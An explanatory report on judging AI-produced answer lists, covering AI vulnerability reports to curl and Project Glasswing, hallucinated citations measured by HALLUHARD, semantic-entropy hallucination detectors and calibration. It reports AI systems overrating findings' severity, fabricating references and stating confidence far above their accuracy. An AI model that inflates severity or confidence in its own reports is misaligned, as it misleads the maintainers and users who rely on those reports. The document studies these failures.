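The November scan has the worst ratio if only confirmed vulnerabilities count as valid answers, and the best if ordinary bugs count too. Of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, curl's maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The ratio under the stricter count is also high partly because curl raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities.

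Suppose a vulnerability is worth 10, an ordinary bug is worth 2, checking a report costs 1, and the maintainers catch every error. The 5 vulnerabilities are worth 50, the 36 ordinary bugs are worth 72, and checking all 45 reports costs 45, so the reports have a net value of 77. If ordinary bugs were worth nothing, the net value would be 5.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows a similar gap on a larger scale. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. The ratio r is therefore 0.10 for someone who wants any real flaw and 0.60 for someone who wants only serious ones.

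Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts that so many of the flaws are real, because Anthropic's public ledger later listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Those counts are weak evidence, since about 2,100 other findings were still waiting for a fix and some withdrawn ones may have been real. The ledger is more informative about severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

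A list with no false reports can still be a poor one. In August 2026, Mythos and an OpenAI scanner found nothing more to report in curl. Within days, the security company AISLE's system produced 29 reports and found six vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). The empty lists took no effort to check, but they missed at least six valid answers.

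A lower ratio of spurious to correct reports (r) makes each check more worthwhile, but the total work can still grow if more reports arrive. In 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports to curl were real vulnerabilities, so r was above 19. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the share was back to 15–16% by April 2026, an r of about 5.5, but reports were arriving twice as fast, which doubled the total work. For every 100 reports in 2025, with fewer than five real vulnerabilities, there were now 200, with about 31.

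In October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days. If each took four hours to assess, a week of reports at that rate would occupy seven people full-time. A list can therefore be worth checking but too long for anyone to check in full. Curl responded by making all but the most serious reports public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy.

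Generating a vulnerability report with AI is cheap, and the person who sends it does not pay for the check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, or about $36 per finding. If a real flaw is worth $1,000 to the application's owner and the review catches every error, reviewing the findings is worth the money if more than one in 28 is real. But someone who pays only for the scan, and might win a reward, gains by sending in every finding, however doubtful.

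Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, partly to remove this incentive. Charging people to submit reports would have worked like a test's penalty for wrong answers, but Stenberg decided against it because international payments are complicated and a fee would deter some people with real findings. By spring, invented reports had practically disappeared, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). The AI tools also improved over those months, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from ending the rewards.

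*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models classified every report using the maintainers' replies, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares.

| AI's role | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | r among decided reports | r if every undecided report is invalid |
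|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| AI helped report a bug that a person found | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| No known role | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 0.95 | 2.4 |

Among reports that maintainers have decided on, those in which AI found the bug have the lowest ratio of invalid to valid reports. But maintainers reached no verdict on most reports of AI-found bugs, and if all the undecided ones were invalid, this group would have the highest ratio. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in validity among decided reports from the same project and quarter, so AI's apparent advantage may come from which projects received its reports and when.

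Fewer than 20% of AI-found bug reports received a maintainer's reply within 30 days. Of the 160 reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and many of these were probably never properly checked. Ignoring a list of answers saves the work of checking it but also discards the valid ones.

AI can make bug reports easier to check by supplying a reproducer, a short test that triggers the bug. Reports in which people used AI for reproduction and testing had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, after adjustment for other factors. But the reproducers can be faulty. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (24%) that reporters said AI had written, compared with 5% of the others.

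Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of AI-found bugs, after rerunning each reproducer and reviewing each claim themselves. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two, and had not clearly decided on the other 14, so r among decided reports was 0.05. The careful review probably explains only part of this low ratio, because all 53 bugs came from fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and 73% of the decided fuzzing reports in the main dataset were also valid. Still, a reporter who has just found a bug can often check it with less effort than a maintainer who has to start from the written report.

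### Requests for supporting literature

When a user asks for sources, a model may cite one that does not exist or one that does not support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and a language model writes two follow-up questions for each. Outside programming, an automatic judge looks up the sources the tested model cites. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist as cited or does not fully support it.

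The table shows results for research questions, with each r calculated from the share before it.

| Model | False references | r for references | Hallucinated claims | r for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 28.1% | 0.39 | 75.3% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 0.07 | 52.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 0.63 | 84.0% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 0.08 | 29.6% | 0.42 |

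The ratio for references matters to someone who wants papers to read. Suppose a real paper saves ten minutes of searching and a false reference wastes five. An unchecked list is then worth having if r is below 2, and all four rows are well below that limit. The judge counts a reference as false if any detail in the citation is wrong, though a reader could still find a real paper cited with the wrong year. *HALLUHARD* does not measure whether the papers are the best ones on the subject.

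Someone who wants to cite the papers as evidence needs the ratio of spurious to correct claims, and claims take longer to check. Two graduate students spent about ten hours extracting and judging just over 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. Suppose a sound citation saves 30 minutes, a false one that gets cited takes two hours to correct, and checking catches 90% of false ones. Using the claims then saves time overall only if the ratio is below 0.25 without checking, or below 25 ÷ 17, about 1.5, with checking.

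None of the four configurations is good enough to use unchecked. When the user checks the citations, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search saves about 18 minutes per sound citation, and GPT-5.2-thinking with web search saves about 6. When answering from memory, both models waste more time than they save. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the limits depend only on the user's costs, so they stay the same.

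A faster check can be better than a more careful one. The automatic judge agreed with the two students' consensus in 87.9% of its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim. If it caught 88% of false claims, rejected no sound ones and took no time, the limit would be 30 ÷ 14.4, or about 2.1, higher than for checking by hand. However, agreement only roughly indicates the share of errors caught, and a real judge also rejects some sound claims.

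On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 33.0% of its claims even with web search, which is 0.49 spurious claims for each correct one (r = 0.49). Under the hypothetical values given above for court cases, a list with that ratio is worth having if the lawyer's checks catch 99% of the errors, but not if they catch 95%.

A false reference can also do harm more than once. A chatbot works partly from its own earlier replies, and between 3.7% and 20.5% of the false references in first replies to research questions came up again later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. If a fifth of accepted errors recur once and do the same harm again, an *h* of 20 becomes 24, and checking becomes worthwhile at a spurious share of 4.6% instead of 5.6%. It is therefore best to check references early in a conversation.

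Hallucination rates rose in later replies on law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. The repeated references fit that explanation but do not prove it, since the follow-up questions may also have been harder. The rate fell in programming, where the follow-ups tended to be narrower.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The formulas treat all correct answers as equally valuable, which is rarely true. In October 2026, curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that a single serious one made the project bring the release forward by a few weeks. If that flaw were worth 500 and the others 10 each, a list missing only that flaw would have nearly the same r but only 30% of the value. When a few answers matter far more than the rest, it helps to ask whether the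 list is likely to include them.

The formulas also assume that people check equally well however long the list is. In 2026, Stenberg described spending almost entire days on security reports and worrying about the health of the team. Tired reviewers work more slowly and miss more errors. If the share of errors they catch falls from 90% to 50%, the limit in the first example drops from 3 to 0.8, so a list that was worth checking when they were fresh may no longer be. A user with limited time may do better to check the most promising answers carefully than to skim them all.

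Some errors are also harder to catch than others. In December 2023, curl received a neat, detailed report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, then questioned the reporter for much of the day before closing the report. An absurd report takes far less time to reject. The wrong report in the November 2026 scan was more dangerous, because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

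As AI systems improve, the obvious errors may disappear first, leaving more plausible ones. With the values from the first example, if checking catches 90% of the errors, a list with an r of 3 breaks even. A list with an r of 1 is worth less if its errors are so plausible that checking catches only half of them, because it then loses 2 per correct answer.

Finally, each further correct answer is usually worth less. Two people who run the same AI tool on curl may report the same flaw, and the second report takes time to check but adds little. Suppose the first correct answer is worth 10 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. At an r of 1/3, with the other values unchanged, the burden of finding one more correct answer averages 2, including the checks on spurious answers and the harm from those that get through. The third correct answer is worth 2.5 and the fourth 1.25,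 so checking past the third is not worthwhile, even if the rest of the list is just as accurate.

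## Detecting hallucination from disagreement between samples

Checking answers takes time, so a quick way to flag doubtful ones would be useful. One popular method is to look for disagreement between a model's answers to the same question, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. This method works well when a question has one valid answer, but it can also flag a model that alternates among several valid ones.

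### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version in three steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A small language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Czechia" and "the Czech Republic" do.
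3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p₁, p₂ and so on, and then the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, if they all have different meanings. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by ln *K* to get a score between 0 and 1, and treats a high score as a sign of possible hallucination.

The question "Which principality borders Austria?" has one valid answer, Liechtenstein. If a model gives that answer in all ten samples, the entropy is zero. If it answers "Liechtenstein" four times, "Monaco" three times and "Andorra" three times, the entropy is 1.09. Only one of these answers can be valid, so at least six of the ten samples are false. In general, if a question has one valid answer and the most common answer makes up a share *m* of the samples, at least a share 1 − *m* of the samples is false.

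Low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can repeat a mistake. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Semantic entropy scored only 0.58 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance, because models repeat many misconceptions with confidence.

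### What happens with several valid answers

The table shows the semantic entropy of five imaginary models asked to name a country that borders Austria. As before, Model B divides 90% of its answers evenly among the eight neighbours and 10% between Croatia and Poland. The figures are for samples large enough to measure these shares accurately.

| Model's answers | Hallucination rate | Semantic entropy |
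|---|---|---|
| Always "Germany" (Model A) | 0% | 0 |
| Always "Croatia" | 100% | 0 |
| Each of the eight neighbours equally often | 0% | 2.08 |
| Model B | 10% | 2.27 |
| Eight countries that do not border Austria, equally often | 100% | 2.08 |

When asked to name a country's neighbour, a model that gives only correct answers can have the same entropy as one that gives only wrong answers. On *HalluScan*'s scale, 40 samples that name each of eight neighbours five times would score 0.56, although every answer is correct.

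Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, describe the same problem in a related measure, the share of samples that agree with a given answer. If 18 of 20 samples correctly name acetaminophen as the active ingredient in Tylenol, agreement with that answer is 0.9, the same as the model's accuracy. If the question instead asks for any over-the-counter headache drug, and six samples name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, 18 of the 20 are still correct, but agreement with acetaminophen is only 0.3.

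To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six valid answers. The questions share templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", so the researchers could vary the number of valid answers by changing the years. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent.

| Valid answers | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement | Confidence from semantic entropy | Confidence the model states |
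|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 60.8 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 49.7 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 92.3 |

More valid answers made the questions easier, yet both sampling-based measures of confidence fell. The model's stated confidence hardly changed, but it was far too high throughout.

Confidence measured by agreement between samples fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the valid answers and so alternates among more of them. If so, detectors that rely on agreement give a model lower confidence scores when it knows more valid answers.

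Detectors rank answers less accurately when questions differ in how many valid answers they have. A correct answer to a question with six valid answers can look less certain than a wrong answer to a question with one. The ranking could still be correct if confidence fell by the same amount for every question. When Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of valid answers, most of the 15 methods they tested became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

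### Missing knowledge and variation among valid answers

A model's answers can vary because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because several answers are valid (aleatoric uncertainty). Better training data can reduce only the first. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) ties hallucination to missing knowledge, since a model that has to answer without the facts is more likely to invent them. A hallucination detector should therefore respond to missing knowledge and ignore variation among valid answers.

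Valid answers can vary because the question is vaguely worded or because it has several answers even when fully specified. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this distinction.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study the fully specified kind. One of their examples asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs are all plausible. They assume that each question has a true distribution of answers, p*, which gives every valid answer a probability. The model has its own distribution, *p*, and its total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two:

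total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures variation among valid answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents missing knowledge. If p* gives each of Austria's eight neighbours a probability of 1/8, the entropy H(p*) is ln 8, or 2.08, for any model. The divergence is zero for a model that names all eight equally often and 0.11 for Model B.

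When only one answer is valid, H(p*) is zero, and the divergence is −ln of the probability that the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is informative in this case. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the valid one. In the Liechtenstein example, no answer has a probability above 0.4, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

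When entropy is low, the proof gives a weaker result that depends on how good the model is on average. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 99% on four-fifths of questions, and its average divergence is 0.3. Each time such a confident answer is wrong, the divergence is at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6. So at most 0.3 ÷ (4.6 × 0.8), or about 8%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

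Neither result holds once several answers may be valid, because the model's distribution *p* over *K* answers then doesn't determine its divergence from the true distribution. Whatever *p* is, the true distribution might be identical to it, and the divergence is then zero. Or the only valid answer might be the one with the lowest probability under *p*. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the divergence is at least ln *K*.

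A program given only how often a model gives each answer therefore cannot distinguish missing knowledge from valid variety in the answers, however many samples it takes. It cannot determine the hallucination rate either, as the imaginary models with an entropy of 2.08 show. The proof does not rule out detectors that use other information, such as a map or a search engine.

### Near-chance results on MAQA*

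To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed true answer distributions for real questions. They took questions from two existing benchmarks, *AmbigQA* and *MAQA*, and estimated each distribution from how often English Wikipedia mentions the relevant facts. For a question about the components of the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They call the resulting datasets AmbigQA* and MAQA*.

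They drew 30 answers per question from each of six models and scored how well each method ranked the questions by divergence. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the greater divergence gets the higher uncertainty estimate, so a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as the single-answer comparison. The table gives the range of scores across models.

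| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small networks trained on the model's internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA*, semantic entropy did little better than chance. Scores fell further as the true distribution became more varied. Where it was most varied, many methods ranked questions in reverse, giving higher uncertainty estimates to those with lower divergence.

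On MAQA*, semantic entropy again worked less well for larger models. Its score fell from 0.69 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.52 with the 27-billion-parameter version, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models have often learned none of the valid answers, so a wide spread in their answers is still a good sign that they lack the knowledge.

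### A partial loss in a controlled comparison

Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 methods on five models, using 539 sets of their three question types: questions with one right answer, questions with several right answers where any one will do, and questions too vague to answer. A judge model graded whether each reply was right.

Their score measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds up to 75% of its answers, starting with the most uncertain. Withholding answers at random scores 0, and withholding every wrong answer first scores 1. The table compares semantic entropy with stated confidence, for which the researchers show the model its own answer and ask how likely it is to be correct.

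| Model | Semantic entropy, one valid answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one valid answer | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |
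| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.611 | 0.262 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse on questions with several valid answers, but semantic entropy remained well above chance. Nearly nine-tenths of its average drop came from the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. It did slightly better on these questions with Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed with Qwen.

The scores for GPT-4.1 are based on few errors, since it got only 28 single-answer questions and 44 questions with several valid answers wrong. Some of those 44 answers may also be valid but missing from the reference list, in which case a detector would score lower for classifying them as correct.

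On the vague questions, by contrast, uncertainty looked low even though nobody could know what the questions meant. Models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and otherwise usually picked one reading and answered confidently, so their samples agreed. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy had an average score of 0.444.

### Why the two studies disagree

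Chance is 0 on Goloburda and colleagues' scale and 0.5 on Tomov and colleagues', so 0.429 on the first is not worse than 0.52 on the second. Even allowing for the different scales, the results differ, since Goloburda and colleagues found a good deal of signal and Tomov and colleagues found almost none.

The choice of questions and models explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies drew on *MAQA* and tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For these three models, Tomov and colleagues' scores for semantic entropy fell from 0.73–0.84 on TriviaQA to 0.53–0.55 on MAQA*, while Goloburda and colleagues' average fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

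A more important difference is that Goloburda and colleagues used the detector to predict whether an answer was valid, while Tomov and colleagues used it to predict how far the model's whole distribution of answers was from one estimated from Wikipedia. Model A, which always answers "Germany", never hallucinates, but its distribution is far from one that includes all eight neighbours.

Splitting the divergence into two parts makes the difference clear. Let *V* be the total probability that a model gives to valid answers, and let *q* be its distribution among those answers alone. Then

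KL(p* ‖ p) = −ln V + KL(p* ‖ q).

The first part depends only on the hallucination rate, which is 1 − V if the model always answers. The second depends on how the model distributes its answers among the valid ones. For Model B, which hallucinates 10% of the time, the first part is 0.11 and the second is zero. For Model A, the first part is zero, but the second is infinite because the model never names seven of the neighbours. Tomov and colleagues avoid this by giving each missing valid answer a probability of 0.01, which makes Model A's divergence 1.95. By this measure, Model A does almost as badly as a model that always answers "Croatia", whose divergence is 2.53.

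The near-chance scores therefore show that semantic entropy does not indicate how closely a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia. They do not show that it is useless for detecting false answers, because matching those frequencies matters little to a user who wants one valid answer. Heat, for example, is a component of the fire triangle even though Wikipedia mentions fuel one more time than heat. Tomov and colleagues defend using these frequencies as the reference because models do better on facts that appear more often in text, and they got similar scores with two other text collections. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as training data grow.

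Their impossibility proof applies to false answers, but it concerns the worst case. In practice, samples often vary more when a model hasn't learned an answer than when it has a few valid ones to choose from, so entropy can still help detect hallucinations.

### Total probability and whole lists

In the split above, only the total *V* matters for hallucination. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) found some evidence in *MAQA* that this total does not fall as the number of valid answers grows. They looked at the probabilities that three small models gave to the first piece of each answer. When a question had more valid answers, the correct answer that the model chose had a lower probability, but the combined probability of the five most likely candidates stayed about the same. Goloburda and colleagues interpret this as the model dividing a stable total among more valid answers.

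Wang and colleagues use the same idea in a detector called Semantic Confidence Aggregation. It measures confidence by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the sample, rather than using only the most likely answer. Suppose a model names each of Austria's eight neighbours equally often. Its confidence in any one of them is 12.5%, but 20 samples will include 7.45 of them on average. If each distinct answer counts once, the average total is 93%. A model that guesses evenly among 365 possible birthdays gets a total of at most 20 ÷ 365, or 5.5%.

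Wang and colleagues report that this method outperformed the best existing methods on a mix of questions with different numbers of valid answers, and still worked well on single-answer questions. It relies on a model making many improbable guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that splits its answers evenly among eight countries that do not border Austria would also get 93%.

Another option is to ask for all the valid answers at once. A model that has learned Austria's neighbours may name a different one each time it is asked for a single neighbour, but it should give the same eight whenever it is asked for the full list. Yang and colleagues asked for lists and compared five samples per question. On general-knowledge questions, agreement between samples predicted correctness with an average score of 78.8 when there were several answers and 81.0 when there was only one, on a scale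 where 50 is chance. The score for entropy, calculated from the probabilities of each answer's first token, fell further, from 74.9 on single-answer questions to 68.2 on questions with several answers, though in a partly different group of models.

The single-answer questions in that comparison were different, so some of the change may come from their difficulty. Agreement between lists also can't reveal errors that a model repeats, such as wrongly including Croatia in every list.

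### Separating readings of a question from answers to it

Other detectors first try to work out whether the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* applies semantic entropy to readings of the question instead of to answers. Given "When did the series The Office end?", a model writes possible clarifications, such as one for the American version and one for the British. A second step merges clarifications with the same meaning, and the entropy of those that remain measures the ambiguity. In the best version, a model also estimates how likely each reading is.

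The method avoids confusing ambiguity with missing knowledge. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both versions of *The Office*, which makes the question look unambiguous. Across three benchmarks, the method averaged 63.3 at detecting ambiguous questions, where 50 is chance, compared with 60.9 for the best method that also generates answers. It used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output text. The gain is small, and both scores are low enough that a system relying on either method would often ask for clarification when none was needed.

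The method explicitly excludes fully specified questions with several valid answers. "Name a country that borders Austria" has one reading, so its entropy over readings is zero. High entropy over answers could still come from either a lack of knowledge or the variety of valid answers.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, add an estimate of ambiguity to an existing detector. They train one program to predict whether a question is ambiguous and another to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. In one version, the error predictor has separate parts for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, weighted by the estimated ambiguity.

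The table shows results for Qwen3 14B, with the same kind of score that Goloburda and colleagues used. The last column uses the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead of an estimate.

| Signal and dataset | Without ambiguity | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
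| Six uncertainty measures, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six uncertainty measures, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains for semantic entropy are large, but ambiguity probably accounts for only part of them, because the yes-or-no ambiguity labels helped less than estimates that are often wrong. The ambiguity predictor scored about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions, where 0.5 is chance. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that its graded estimates carry more information than yes-or-no labels. The estimates probably also helped more because the predictor draws on other signals from the model that semantic entropy lacks. When the detector already had all six uncertainty measures, estimated ambiguity added less than 0.02.

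One of their examples shows how much a small difference in estimated ambiguity can matter. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two plausible answers, 256 in total or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A detector based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while a version that also used estimated ambiguity gave zero. The ambiguity estimate was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer.

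### Comparing different models

A second model can help detect errors that the first repeats in every sample. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty. Disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the confident answer was wrong. For example, if one model keeps naming Sydney as Australia's capital and the others say Canberra, the disagreement reveals the error.

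However, comparing models has the same weakness as comparing samples when a question has several valid answers. One model may always answer "Germany" and another "Slovenia", and both are right. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, disagreement among three models was the best signal on TriviaQA for most of the models, but no better than chance on MAQA*.

It makes more sense to show the second model the first one's answer and ask whether it is valid. Two models that name different neighbours of Austria can still agree that both answers are valid. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this in which a single model judged its own answer while looking at several candidates. As the number of valid answers rose from one to six, the model's average confidence stayed at about 88%, while confidence based on agreement fell from 51% to 36%. But accuracy was only 48% to 62%, so the model approved far too many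 of its own answers. Judging answers one at a time avoids penalizing variety, but independent evidence is still needed.

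## What hallucination rates say about trustworthiness

A hallucination rate is an average over many answers. If 5% of a model's answers are spurious, an answer picked at random has a 95% chance of being valid, so the rate is a rough guide to how far to trust a single answer. How far to trust a whole list, or a system over thousands of uses, also depends on how the errors cluster.

### Trust in an item, a list and a system

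Suppose each item in a ten-item list has a 95% chance of being valid. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is valid is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But errors are often correlated, because a model that misreads a question or knows little about its subject tends to get several items wrong at once. The table shows four ways in which 5% of items can be wrong. The last column gives the chance that a second item is wrong after a user finds one wrong.

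| How the errors fall | Lists free of error | Second item also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per list | 50% | 0% |
| Independently | 60% | 5% |
| 1% of items on nine questions in ten, 41% on the tenth | 81% | 34% |
| Whole lists are right or wrong | 95% | 100% |

The share of perfect lists ranges from 50% to 95% even though the hallucination rate is the same. When errors cluster, perfect lists are more common and faulty lists are worse. Spot checks are also more useful, because finding one error is a good reason to distrust the rest of the list. Real errors do not always cluster much. In the GPT-4-based legal system that Das and colleagues tested, errors were distributed almost as if they were independent.

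Over many uses, a benchmark's hallucination rate is a good guide to the rate a user will see if the user's questions resemble the benchmark's. In the third row of the table, 1% of items will be spurious for someone who asks only easy questions, and 41% for someone who asks only hard ones. *ListQA*'s overall scores, for example, are a poor guide to how models perform on African and Asian subjects, where they did worst.

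Errors can also be correlated between users. If a model recommends the same wrong drug to everyone who asks, colleagues who compare answers will find no disagreement, and many people may act on the same mistake.

### Calibration item by item

A model can help users tell sound items from doubtful ones by giving a confidence for each. These confidences are calibrated if 80% of the items marked 80% likely are valid, and likewise at every other level. To test this, a grader groups items by stated confidence and counts the valid ones in each group. With 100 items in the 80% group, the margin of error is eight percentage points. The grader also needs a complete reference list. If the list lacks a fifth of the valid answers, only 64% of the items in the 80% group will match it, and a well-calibrated model will look overconfident.

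Calibrated confidences show how many errors to expect. If a model gives Germany a 99% chance of bordering Austria, Liechtenstein 80% and Croatia 30%, the expected number of wrong items is 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.7, or 0.91. This sum is correct even if the errors are correlated. The chance that the whole list is correct is harder to calculate, because multiplying the three confidences works only if the errors are independent.

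Two systems with the same spurious share can deserve different levels of trust. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, 80 of them valid. System X states all its answers the same way, while System Y marks 30 of its answers as doubtful.

| Answers | Valid | Spurious | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, all | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| System Y, unmarked | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| System Y, marked doubtful | 12 | 18 | 60% |

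A user with time to check 30 answers would catch about six of System X's spurious answers by checking a random 30, leaving about 14. The same user would catch 18 of System Y's by checking the marked answers, leaving two. With the costs in the first break-even example, System Y's unmarked answers are good enough to accept without checking.

Calibration alone does not produce this benefit. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't show which answers are wrong. To be useful, the confidences must also discriminate, meaning that valid answers get higher values than spurious ones.

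Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a discrimination score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the valid ones. At a score of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published methods, including semantic entropy, mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A very low hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model is withholding many valid answers.

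### Whether a labelled guess is a hallucination

Suppose the Austria reply listed its six real neighbours and then added "possibly Croatia and Poland". It contains two hallucinations if every false answer counts as one, but none if a hallucination is an error that the model states with unwarranted confidence. Yona and colleagues argued for the second definition in May 2026, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) did so in October.

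The narrower definition is not yet standard. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% distinguished detecting it from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

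The table shows the rates under both definitions for four versions of the Austria reply. Each version names six real neighbours and two countries that don't border Austria, Croatia and Poland. The rates are shares of all eight items.

| Version of the reply | Every false answer counts | Only confident errors count |
|---|---|---|
| No item hedged | 25% | 25% |
| Only Croatia and Poland hedged | 25% | 0% |
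| All eight items hedged | 25% | 0% |
| Only the six real neighbours hedged | 25% | 25% |

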